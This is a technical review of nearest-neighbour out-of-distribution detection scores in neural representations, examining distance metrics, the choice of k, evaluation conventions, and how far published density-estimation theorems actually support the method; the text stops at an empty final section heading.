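# Nearest-neighbour novelty scores in neural representations: theoretical guarantees and sensitivity to the distance metric and the number of neighbours

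## How a nearest-neighbour novelty score works

A nearest-neighbour novelty score estimates how unfamiliar an input is to a neural network. The network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers. The score is the distance from that list to the nearest lists that the network produced for familiar data, usually its training set. A large distance is a reason to distrust the network's answer.

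The list of numbers is the input's representation, or embedding, and the part of the network that computes it is the encoder. Engineers usually take the representation from the second-to-last layer, before the final layer converts it into a score for each class. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, it has 2,048 entries. Distances between representations tend to reflect how similar two inputs are better than distances between raw pixels. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value but usually changes the representation very little.

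A deployed model needs a novelty check because an ordinary classifier assigns one of its known classes to every input, even one that belongs to none of them. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving system trained on images of cars and pedestrians in cities that then encounters a kangaroo. A rare disease in a medical scan and a new kind of defect on a production line pose the same problem. With a novelty score, the system can at least slow down or pass the case to a person.

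Researchers call data in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same distribution as the familiar data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. Where they draw the line depends partly on their purpose. Li and colleagues count a change of lighting or weather among the sources of OOD inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because a dog classifier should still recognise it. It formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability falls in a region where the ID distribution has almost none. Distance between representations is only a proxy for this. For example, if an encoder maps a kangaroo and a cyclist to the same vector, both get the same score under any distance metric.

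Nearest-neighbour novelty scores predate their use in deep learning. In 1998 Knorr and Ng defined an outlier as a point with too few others within a distance d, which left the user to guess d and gave no ranking. In 2000 Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, removed the need for d by ranking every point by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and declaring the top n to be outliers. The same year Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, objected that a single distance scale fails when clusters differ in density. Their example has a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. If the stray point is closer to the tight cluster than the loose cluster's points are to one another, no setting of Knorr and Ng's rule flags it without also flagging points in the loose cluster. They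 proposed the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point's neighbours with the density around the point itself. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a larger one means the point is isolated. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, applied the neighbour distance to the representations of an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, made the method standard for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio*, raise an objection similar to the one in *LOF*, arguing that the plain neighbour distance ignores the local geometry of the representations, and that irrelevant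 background features affect it.

### The algorithm

Suppose there are n familiar inputs and the engineer has chosen a number of neighbours, k. The version of the procedure that Sun and colleagues published works as follows.

1. Pass every familiar input through the encoder, which gives n vectors.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction counts. This step is normalization. Store the results as the reference set.
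3. Encode and normalize the new input in the same way. Call its vector z.
4. Compute the distance from z to every stored vector and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
5. Take the k-th distance in the sorted list. This is the neighbour score, r_k(z).
6. Compare r_k(z) with a threshold. Flag the input as novel if the score exceeds it.

The engineer sets the threshold using only ID data, ideally a calibration set kept out of both training and the reference set. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the engineer computes their scores and takes the 950th-lowest as the threshold, so that 95% of these inputs pass as familiar. Scoring the reference data against itself is unsuitable because each stored vector is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. Even if self-matches are excluded, training has often pulled the stored vectors closer together than new ID inputs will be.

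Setting the threshold needs no OOD data, but choosing k often does. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), for example, selects k on a validation set of OOD images from the OpenOOD benchmark. So although the method uses no OOD examples when it decides whether an input is OOD, its settings may still reflect the OOD examples that were available for tuning.

The main drawback is the storage and computation that the search requires. The ImageNet-1K training set has 1.2 million images. If each is stored as a vector of 2,048 four-byte entries, the reference set takes up about ten gigabytes, and an exact search compares every new input with all the stored vectors. *ReMaD* (2026), which adapts classifiers to new domains, does not use neighbour search, partly for this reason. Libraries for approximate search are considerably faster but may miss a true neighbour.

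### Three distances

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. For vectors u and v it is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries:

‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 1 for vectors at right angles.

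Mahalanobis distance rescales directions by how much the familiar data vary along them. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the data,

d_M(u, v) = √((u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v))

Suppose the familiar data have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. A displacement of 5 then counts as 0.5 along the first axis and as 5 along the second. To search for neighbours under this distance, one can multiply every vector by Σ^(−1/2), which is called whitening, and then use Euclidean distance.

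In the OOD literature, however, "Mahalanobis" usually refers to a different detector, which uses no neighbours. *ReMaD* describes it as storing the mean vector of each class and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. For ImageNet-1K, the stored values take up about 25 megabytes instead of ten gigabytes. This saving depends on assuming that each class forms a single cluster around its mean and that all the clusters have the same shape. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes a range of such methods, from compact summaries of the familiar data to very local comparisons with stored examples; the neighbour score is one of the local methods.

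Normalization removes the difference between Euclidean and cosine rankings. If u and v both have length 1, then

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(u, v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Distance always rises as similarity falls, so both measures pick the same k-th neighbour and rank test inputs in the same order of novelty. Yang and colleagues therefore compute dot products instead of Euclidean distances. On one ImageNet benchmark, their detector scored the test data in 10 seconds, compared with 30 for the standard search, although it also kept only half of the reference vectors.

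The equivalence holds for the distance to the k-th neighbour, but it can fail for an average over neighbours, because the square root in the Euclidean distance compresses large values. With k = 2, for example, one input might have neighbours at cosine distances 0 and 0.5, and another might have both neighbours at 0.2. The cosine averages are 0.25 and 0.2, so the first input ranks as more novel. The Euclidean distances are 0 and 1 for the first input and 0.63 twice for the second, which gives averages of 0.5 and 0.63, so the second ranks as more novel. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) averages over neighbours and calls the two distances equivalent after normalization. Both distances do select the same neighbours, but the averages are not equivalent.

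The name "KNN" covers several formulas, and averaging over neighbours is common. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, averages the Euclidean distances to the nearest 20 or 50 neighbours after normalization. The formula in *Catalyst* (2026) also averages, but has no normalization step. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses only the cosine distance to the k-th neighbour. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), which concerns source code, averages cosine similarities and repeats the calculation for eight values of k between 1 and 100. Two papers can therefore report different "KNN" results for the same network and data even if neither has made a mistake.

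### How researchers measure performance

Most comparisons rely on two numbers. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more novel than a random ID input. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts a tie as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank ID inputs as more novel than OOD inputs. AUROC does not use a threshold, so it does not measure performance at a particular alarm setting.

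FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%.

FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is used here with ID as the positive class. A false positive is therefore an OOD input that the detector accepts, or a missed detection. This can confuse readers from safety engineering, where a false positive is normally a false alarm. An FPR95 of 30% means that the detector catches 70% of OOD inputs while raising false alarms on 5% of ID inputs.

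Not every paper follows this convention. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but swap the positive and negative classes without explanation. The first *OpenOOD* (2022) treated ID as the positive class, and Zhang and colleagues treated OOD as positive in version 1.5. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD the positive class but still sets the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly.

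Swapping which class counts as positive can change FPR95 a great deal. For example, 100 ID inputs might have novelty scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, while 90 of 100 OOD inputs score 200 and the other 10 score 50.5. The 90 outrank every ID input and the 10 outrank half of them, so AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, whichever class is positive. With ID as the positive class, a threshold that accepts 95 of the ID inputs also accepts the 10 low-scoring OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 10%. With OOD as the positive class, the threshold must drop below 50.5 to catch 95 of the OOD inputs. Half of the ID inputs are then flagged as OOD, so FPR95 is 50%.

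### Two small examples

Both k and the distance need to be chosen carefully. As an example, we can score two new points, 20.5 and 7, against seven reference points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 and 21.

| k | Score of 20.5 | Score of 7 | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 5 | 20.5 |

The point 20.5 has only two close neighbours. Its third-nearest neighbour is the point at 4, across the gap, so the score jumps from 0.5 to 16.5 at k = 3. A similar jump occurs whenever k exceeds the size of a small, isolated cluster. Averaging the distances makes the jump smaller but doesn't prevent the swap in ranking, since the mean distances at k = 3 are 5.8 and 4.

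The right order depends on what the points at 20 and 21 represent, which can't be determined from the seven positions alone. If they are a rare but genuine kind of familiar input, such as night scenes in a mostly daytime collection, a small k gives the sensible answer. k = 3 does better if they are two corrupted records in the training data.

The choice of distance can change which vector is more novel. With a single reference vector, (10, 0), the new vectors (4, 0) and (9, 4) have Euclidean distances of 6 and √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12, so (4, 0) is more novel. But (4, 0) points in the same direction as the reference vector, so its cosine distance is 0. The cosine distance of (9, 4) is 1 − 9/√97 ≈ 0.086, which makes (9, 4) more novel. Normalizing the vectors before computing Euclidean distances also gives the cosine order, because it discards length. Whether discarding length helps depends on whether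 the length of a representation carries information about novelty in the network being used.

Mahalanobis distance can rank either point as closer, depending on the standard deviation along each axis. With standard deviations of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the distances are 0.6 for (4, 0) and about 4.0 for (9, 4). Swapping the standard deviations changes the distances to 6 and about 1.1, respectively.

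Real reference sets hold tens of thousands or millions of vectors with hundreds of entries each, and researchers report averages over whole test sets. In those averages, swaps between individual inputs might cancel out, or they might add up until one method overtakes another. Experiments are needed to measure how much the results depend on k, the distance and the encoder. A separate question is what researchers have proved about the score, and what they had to assume about the data and the encoder to prove it.

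## Theorems that link neighbour distance to density

Most theorems about the neighbour score concern density, the amount of probability per unit of volume around a point. An input's k-th nearest neighbour is closer where familiar data are denser, so the distance can be used to estimate density. Novelty detection requires this estimate to be accurate with the number of reference vectors available, and it requires OOD inputs to fall where familiar data are sparse. The theorems mostly address the first condition and assume the second.

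### From distance to density

Suppose the reference set holds n normalized vectors with m entries each. They lie on the surface of a sphere, and that surface has m − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of a globe has two. Draw a ball around a new vector z with radius r_k(z). It contains k of the n reference vectors, so its probability is roughly k/n. The patch of the sphere inside it has an area of about c·r_k(z)^(m−1), where c depends only on m. Dividing probability by area gives the k-NN density estimate:

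p̂(z) = k / (c·n·r_k(z)^(m−1))

Since k, c, n and m are the same for every input, the estimated density depends only on r_k(z) and falls as r_k(z) rises. Ranking inputs from largest to smallest neighbour distance therefore ranks them from lowest to highest estimated density. The area formula is accurate only for small patches, but the exact area also grows with the radius, so using it would give the same ranking.

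The density estimates are implausible in high dimensions, but a detector uses only their order. If m is 512 and two inputs have neighbour distances of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives a density 1.1^511 (about 10^21) times as high at the input with the smaller distance.

In *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, Zhao and Lai (2020) use the fact that, for continuous data, the true probability inside the ball follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution whatever the density. They write k − 1 instead of k in the numerator, which makes the estimate correct on average if the density is constant within the ball. Their variance calculation then gives a typical relative error from sampling noise of about 1/√(k − 2), or 14% for k = 50 and 3% for k = 1,000. A larger k reduces this noise but requires a larger ball, so the estimate averages over places where the density differs and, near the edge of the data,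 over empty space.

With k = 1, more data do not remove the noise in the density estimate. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators* (2016) notes that, for fixed k, suitably rescaled neighbour distances approach an Erlang distribution as n grows. For k = 1 this is the exponential distribution. It follows that if two points have non-overlapping nearest-neighbour balls and one lies in a region twice as dense as the other, the point in the denser region has the larger nearest-neighbour distance with probability 1/3, however many reference vectors there are. At k = 50 the probability of this wrong order is below one in a thousand. A detector can still work well with k = 1 if OOD inputs lie much farther out than ID inputs, but its success then depends little on accurate density estimation.

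### The Bayes-classifier theorem

Sun and colleagues gave the deep version of the neighbour score its best-known theoretical justification, their Theorem 6.1. In their model, a share w of test inputs is OOD and the rest is ID. Write p_in for the density of ID representations and p_out for the density of OOD representations. They assume that OOD data are spread evenly over the places where ID data are rare: p_out equals a constant c₀ wherever p_in is below a cut-off c₁, and is zero everywhere else. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is ID is

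P(ID | z) = (1 − w)·p_in(z) / [(1 − w)·p_in(z) + w·p_out(z)]

The Bayes classifier, which is the best possible rule when all the densities are known, accepts z if this probability is at least a required level t. The theorem equates thresholding r_k with applying this classifier after replacing p_in with its k-NN estimate p̂.

The proof is short. Define a density cut-off

T = t·w·c₀ / [(1 − t)(1 − w)]

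and let the estimated OOD density equal c₀ where p̂ is below T and zero elsewhere. If p̂(z) is at least T, the estimated OOD density is zero, so the estimated probability of ID is 1 and the classifier accepts. If p̂(z) is below T, a little algebra shows that the estimated probability of ID is below t, so the classifier rejects. The classifier therefore accepts exactly when p̂(z) ≥ T. Because p̂ falls as r_k rises, that is the same as accepting when r_k(z) is at most

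[k / (c·n·T)]^(1/(m−1))

The theorem is an identity between two ways of writing the same rule. It holds for any reference set, even a tiny or badly unrepresentative one, because both sides use the same estimate. The proof places the OOD cut-off at the one value of T that makes the two sides agree. It does not require the estimated OOD density to integrate to one, so c₀ is free, and any threshold matches the estimated Bayes classifier for some value of c₀. In their introduction, Sun and colleagues describe the result as equivalence to the Bayes-optimal estimator, but the theorem establishes equivalence only to the estimated Bayes classifier.

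Even a perfect density estimate would not close the gap completely. The model's cut-off is c₁ and the theorem's is T, and the two are equal for only one value of t. Suppose half of the test inputs are OOD, c₀ is 1, c₁ is 0.5, and the classifier accepts an input only if its probability of being ID is at least t = 1/2. Then T is 1. Under the model, no OOD data fall where the ID density is between 0.5 and 1, so inputs there are certain to be ID, yet the neighbour rule rejects them. Setting t to 1/3 would remove this discrepancy.

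The uniform assumption matters more in practice. A vector drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 512 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given reference vector, at a distance close to √2. An encoder trained on natural images is unlikely to spread any inputs that evenly. Real OOD inputs share edges, textures and backgrounds with familiar ones, and their representations may cluster in a few regions, some of them dense with ID data. Sun and colleagues adopt the uniform model because they have no prior knowledge of the OOD distribution, and present the theorem as a complement to experiments on particular OOD datasets.

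Older results come closer to an optimality guarantee for evenly spread anomalies. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) turns neighbour statistics into a score between 0 and 1 and proves that it converges to a p-value as the data grow. The p-value of an input is the share of familiar data whose density is no higher than the input's. *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* (2015) and *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) build on this score. Under technical conditions on the density, the points with a p-value of at least 0.05 form the minimum volume set, the smallest region that contains 95% of familiar data. If anomalies are evenly spread, no other region that accepts 95% of familiar data accepts fewer anomalies. These theorems need only the order of the densities to be right, but they describe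 the limit of ever more data and give no figure for 50,000 vectors.

### How quickly the estimate converges

Only one part of the analysis by Sun and colleagues connects the estimate to the true density. It is a lemma, which they attribute to Zhao and Lai, stating that the expected error at a point shrinks at a rate governed by

(k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + k^(−1/2)

The dimension term, (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), reflects the size of the ball, and the sampling term, k^(−1/2), reflects the noise from having only k neighbours. Both have to go to zero, so k must grow without limit while k/n goes to zero. The lemma lists only the requirement on k/n.

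Zhao and Lai prove a more limited result than the lemma suggests. Their bound assumes that the data occupy a bounded region with an edge of limited size, that the density there lies between two positive constants, and that it is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. The bound also applies to the total error over that region, which can be small even when the errors at a few points are large. For a single point, their proof also includes the probability that the ball crosses the edge of the region, which can be close to 1 near the edge. The detector can be run on any vectors without distributional assumptions, as Sun and colleagues say, but this guarantee of convergence depends on the assumptions above.

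The settings Sun and colleagues used in their experiments show how slowly the dimension term shrinks. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10, contains small photographs in ten classes and has 50,000 training images.

| Reference set | k | Dimension | Dimension term | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, n = 50,000, m = 512 | 50 | 511 | 0.987 | 0.141 |
| ImageNet, n = 1.28 million, m = 2,048 | 1,000 | 2,047 | 0.997 | 0.032 |
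| CIFAR-10, if the data had 10 dimensions | 50 | 10 | 0.501 | 0.141 |
| ImageNet, if the data had 10 dimensions | 1,000 | 10 | 0.489 | 0.032 |

The dimension term decays slowly. A value of 1 would mean no progress, and 50,000 images have reduced it only to 0.987. Because the bound omits constants, this value does not correspond to an error of any known size. With k = 50 and m = 512, reducing the term to 0.5 would take more than 10^155 reference vectors. If the data had ten dimensions, the existing images would already be enough, although halving the term again would take about 52 million.

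Zhao and Lai also prove that, for the hardest densities that meet their assumptions, no method has a total error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of vectors and d is the dimension. The neighbour estimate reaches that rate when k grows like n^(2/(d+2)). For 50,000 vectors, this formula gives a k of about 1 in 511 dimensions and 6 in ten dimensions. These figures again leave out constants, so they offer little help in choosing between k = 10 and k = 200.

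Zhao and Lai also prove two results that bear more directly on novelty detection. First, if the region that the data occupy is unknown, no estimator can make the largest error go to zero, because it cannot distinguish a point just inside the edge from one just outside, where many difficult OOD inputs plausibly lie. Second, if the data have no edge but thin out indefinitely, as with a Gaussian distribution, the plain neighbour estimate falls off so slowly far from the data that its total error is infinite. Zhao and Lai fix this by capping the radius and counting the points within the cap. Normalized vectors lie on a sphere, which is bounded, so they cannot have infinite tails, but a density that fades to zero on the sphere still violates the assumption of a positive minimum.

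*Optimal rates for k-NN density and mode estimation* (Dasgupta and Kpotufe, 2014) gives sharper bounds for individual inputs. With high probability, the bounds hold at all points at once, and they depend on how much the density varies near each point instead of on one smoothness constant for the whole space. Where the density is positive and locally Lipschitz, and k grows neither too slowly nor too fast, the error is at most of order f(x)/√k, where f(x) is the true density at x. The proof uses a general theorem that the share of sample points in a ball is close to the ball's true probability, for all balls simultaneously. A ball around x with a true probability slightly above k/n therefore contains at least k points, and one slightly below contains fewer, so r_k(x) lies between their radii. If the density hardly changes within those radii of x, the estimate must be close to f(x).

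In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) apply Zhao and Lai's rate to the gap between the average estimated densities of ID and OOD inputs. They show that the estimated gap is at least the true gap minus an error of order (k/n)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2), and conclude that ID and OOD data are hard to tell apart when the vectors have many dimensions. They give the example of 50,000 points spread evenly in a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds ten of the points needs sides of about 0.996, so the neighbourhood spans nearly the full width of the space in every dimension.

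Their theorem gives only a lower bound, however, so a larger error term weakens the bound without showing whether the gap itself shrinks. The cube also overstates the difficulty if representations vary in only a few directions. The number of these directions, called the intrinsic dimension, can be far smaller than the length of the vector. For data on a smooth surface with b dimensions, the ball's probability grows like r^b, so b replaces m − 1 in the density estimate. Ranking by distance is still equivalent to ranking by estimated density if b is the same everywhere. If one class varies in three directions and another in thirty, equal neighbour distances no longer imply equal densities.

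### Perfect recall and preserved ranking

Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove guarantees for a finite reference set. They define an OOD input as one at which the density of familiar representations is exactly zero, and they assume that this density is smooth across the whole space, so that it fades to zero at the edge of the data without a sudden drop. Their condition allows several degrees of smoothness. In the Lipschitz case, with L for the largest rate of change and v_d for the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, their Theorem 1 uses the threshold

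r = [k / (2·L·n·v_d)]^(1/(d+1))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every point of zero density has r_k above r, which gives perfect recall of OOD inputs. Any point with r_k at or above r has a density of at most

λ = 5·L^(d/(d+1))·[k / (n·v_d)]^(1/(d+1))

so false alarms occur only where familiar data are rare.

The argument for recall starts from a point with density zero. Because the density can rise by at most L per unit of distance, a ball of radius r around the point has a probability of at most L·v_d·r^(d+1), which equals k/(2n) for the chosen r. The ball should therefore contain fewer than k reference vectors, so the k-th neighbour lies outside it. If instead the density at a point exceeds λ, it stays high throughout the ball, so the ball has a probability of at least 2k/n and the k-th neighbour lies inside.

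Corollary 1 turns this into a bound on the false alarm rate by also assuming a limit on how many ID inputs have low density. If the share of ID inputs with density at most u is no more than C·u^η, for constants C and η, the rule flags at most a share C·λ^η of them. The printed corollary omits the exponent η, so it is correct only when η = 1. Even then, the bound falls very slowly in high dimensions as the reference set grows. With d = 512 and k fixed, a reference set a thousand times larger lowers the bound by 1.3%.

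Theorem 2 concerns ranking. If the density at one point exceeds the density at another by more than

C′·(16·log(2/δ)·√(d·log n)/√k + (k/n)^(1/d))

where C′ is a constant that depends on the density, then the denser point has the smaller neighbour distance. The proof bounds the error of the density estimate at every point by half of this gap, so the errors cannot reverse the order. The authors treat the ball's radius as being of order (k/n)^(1/d) everywhere, which fails where the density fades to zero. Repairing this would make the rate slightly slower, a negligible change when d is 512.

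The condition on k is a much larger obstacle. Both theorems require

k ≥ 256·log(2/δ)²·d·log n

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) with 50,000 reference vectors in 512 dimensions, k must be at least 19.3 million, nearly 400 times the size of the reference set. At this n and δ, no k satisfies the condition in two or more dimensions. In 512 dimensions, the reference set would need about 31 million vectors for any k to satisfy it, and k would then have to equal the size of the whole set. Even if the intrinsic dimension were ten, the smallest permitted k for the 1.28 million images of ImageNet would be about 490,000, more than a third of the reference set.

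The proof seems to need a k four times as large. It uses the inequality k/2 ≥ 16·log(2/δ)·√(d·log n)·√k, which holds only if k is at least 1,024·log(2/δ)²·d·log n, or about 77 million in the 512-dimensional case. Dasgupta and Kpotufe state this larger requirement in the corresponding lemma.

Bahri and colleagues use k = 1 in their main experiments, so their theorems give no guarantee for the detector they tested. That detector also averages rescaled neighbour distances over several layers, unlike the one in the theorems. Its threshold cannot come from the formula for r, because nobody knows L for a real encoder.

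Bahri and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small, old image network, on CIFAR-10 for ten passes through the data. They then tested whether the neighbour score could separate CIFAR-10 test images from images in other datasets. AUROC was 0.960 against Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, but 0.381 against SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The SVHN result is well below chance. A random house number scored as more novel than a random CIFAR-10 image only 38% of the time, although the network had never trained on house numbers.

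An AUROC below 0.5 can occur even when a score ranks representations perfectly by density. If the encoder maps house numbers to denser regions than CIFAR-10 test images, a correct density ranking rates the house numbers as less novel. The theorems define OOD by the density of representations, but a photograph that is OOD as an image can have a representation where that density is high. Bahri and colleagues could still partly separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 using the network's confidence in its predicted class, which gave an AUROC of 0.725, but the same score gave only 0.356 on Omniglot.

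Neighbour scores separate the same pair of datasets well with other encoders. Sun and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.955 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a larger network, ResNet-18, and 0.995 when they trained it with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. Their detector also used normalization, a larger k and a single layer, so the encoder may not account for the whole improvement. Still, these results show that SVHN is not inherently too similar to CIFAR-10 for a neighbour score to detect.

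Bahri and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to train with label smoothing, which replaces a label such as "100% cat" with a slightly less certain one. Suppose that training shrinks the region of familiar data towards a central point, and draws OOD points towards the edge of that region by a smaller factor. Distances between familiar points then shrink proportionally more than distances from OOD points to the data, so the ratio of OOD to ID neighbour distances rises. The proposition applies to OOD points that start at least some fixed distance from the data. Bahri and colleagues assume this contraction and do not derive it from label smoothing. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, label smoothing made essentially no difference to the AUROC, which was 0.384 without it.

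### Reference sets that contain anomalies

So far the reference set has contained only familiar data. In *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019) study an unlabelled reference set in which a fraction ε of the data is anomalous. By contrast, w in the model of Sun and colleagues is the fraction of test inputs that are OOD.

Their main quantity is the distance-to-measure. For the whole distribution, let r_p(x) be the radius of the smallest ball around x that has probability p. Choose a fraction s, and average r_p(x) over all p from 0 to s, with a power q that controls the weight of the larger radii:

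d(x) = [(1/s)·∫₀ˢ r_p(x)^q dp]^(1/q)

For a finite sample, s becomes k/n and the integral becomes an average over the k nearest neighbours. Setting q = 1 gives the mean distance to these neighbours, and letting q go to infinity gives r_k. The theorems therefore cover the averaged scores that many papers call "KNN", whereas the simple density formula does not.

One assumption is that when the probability inside the ball changes by a small amount, the ball's radius changes by at most C times that amount. This excludes abrupt jumps in the radius, such as the one at k = 3 in the earlier example of seven points on a line. Familiar data that form small, widely separated clusters can violate the assumption when k/n is close to the share of data in one cluster.

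Under this assumption Gu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the neighbour distance differs from its ideal value r_p(x) by at most C·(β² + β·√p) for every x at once, where p = k/n and

β² = (4/n)·[(d + 1)·log(2n) + log(8/δ)]

Dimension is a multiplier here rather than an exponent, which looks far better than (k/n)^(1/d), but the guarantee is still weak at the scale of CIFAR-10. With n = 50,000, k = 50, d = 512 and δ = 0.05, the uncertainty about the probability inside the ball, β² + β·√p, is about 0.49, while the ball is supposed to have a probability of k/n = 0.001. No k up to 50,000 would make the uncertainty smaller than k/n. If the vectors occupied a flat ten-dimensional subspace, k would have to exceed about 1,400 to achieve this.

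A companion bound covers only the points already in the sample and does not depend on dimension. In the same setting, it reduces the uncertainty to about 0.0037, and k needs to be only about 290 for the uncertainty to fall below k/n. This bound can be used when searching a stored dataset for corrupted records, but a deployed detector scores new inputs, so the weaker bound applies.

To get from accurate distances to correct decisions, Gu and colleagues assume that familiar and anomalous data occupy separate regions at least η apart. They also assume that a ball of radius r around a familiar point x contains at least a share a(x)·r^b of the familiar data, or all of it once r is large enough. The exponent b is the intrinsic dimension, and a(x) is larger deep inside the familiar region than at its edge.

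Their separation result is easiest to see for the score r_k. Around a familiar point, a ball reaches probability s by the time its radius is

[s / ((1 − ε)·a(x))]^(1/b)

A ball around an anomaly with a radius below η contains no familiar data, so its probability is at most ε. If s is larger than ε, a ball with probability s must therefore have a radius of at least η. Familiar points with a large enough a(x) then have smaller scores than every anomaly. Gu and colleagues call the set of these points the safety zone. Errors can occur only for familiar points outside the zone, near the edge of the familiar region. If a margin h is added to the requirement to allow for estimation error, the result holds with high probability for distances computed from a sample as well as for the ideal distances.

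This condition becomes harder to meet as the intrinsic dimension b increases. Suppose 1% of the reference set is anomalous, s is 0.02, a(x) is 1 everywhere and there is no estimation error. The safety zone then covers all familiar data if η exceeds (0.02/0.99)^(1/b). This threshold is 0.02 for b = 1, 0.68 for b = 10 and 0.99 for b = 511. Since a(x) = 1 means that a ball of radius 1 contains all the familiar data, anomalies in high dimensions have to be almost as far from the familiar region as that region is wide.

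The condition that k/n exceed ε is necessary, and Gu and colleagues give a counterexample in which all the anomalies lie at a single point. If their share of the data is at least k/n, a ball of radius zero around that point contains at least k/n of the probability, so the anomalies score zero, lower than any familiar input. In a reference set of 50,000, for example, 600 copies of the same corrupted record would score zero for every k up to 600, and new inputs corrupted in the same way would also be classed as familiar.

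In Sun and colleagues' experiments, k/n was 0.1% for CIFAR-10 and 0.08% for ImageNet, so the guarantee would hold only for contamination below those levels. Raising k protects against more contamination but makes small, genuine clusters look novel.

### Directions that the encoder suppresses

All of these results take the representations as given. A recent theorem in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where training has removed the relevant information from them. It concerns classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as microscope slides of tissue or satellite photographs. Every class shares the domain's general appearance, so that appearance does not help the network tell the classes apart. Training therefore tends to concentrate the representations in the few directions that separate the classes and to suppress the other directions.

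Their Theorem 1 splits each representation into a part inside this class subspace and a part outside it. Suppose ID and OOD inputs look similar inside the subspace, with a discrepancy of at most ε′, and the part outside has an average squared length of at most τ². The theorem then bounds the Wasserstein distance between the ID and OOD distributions of the neighbour score by L_k·ε′ + 4·L_k·τ², where L_k is at most 1. This distance is the average amount by which one set of scores must move to match the other. The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem to show that projecting two vectors onto the subspace changes their squared distance only by the squared length of the part of their difference that lies outside it, which is small on average.

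That step bounds squared distances. For the neighbour distance itself, the argument supports a bound of order τ, which is larger than τ² when τ is small. For example, if a dense reference set lies along a line and an OOD input sits at height τ above it, the input's neighbour distance is about τ.

A small Wasserstein distance also does not imply that detection fails. If all ID scores are below 0.01 and all OOD scores are between 0.02 and 0.03, the distributions are very close, but AUROC is 1 because it depends only on the order of the scores. Yang, Kar and colleagues describe their bounds as diagnostic and do not claim that they are tight. In 38 of 40 runs with ordinary training, they also found that more of the representation lay outside the class subspace for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. The suppressed directions still carried some signal, but Euclidean distance gave it little weight.

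Their measurements suggest that low intrinsic dimension may not be enough for the density theorems to ensure reliable OOD detection. In six of their eight datasets, the effective rank of the representations, a measure of how many directions carry substantial variance, was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. For the satellite images in EuroSAT, it was about 8, in vectors with 2,048 entries. Effective rank describes the data as a whole and can differ from the local intrinsic dimension, but it suggests that the local dimension is nearer to ten than to 2,000, which would make density estimation much easier. However, compressing the representations this much can also remove the directions that would have distinguished OOD inputs, in which case the detector estimates the density accurately and still accepts those inputs.

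### Assumptions behind all the density results

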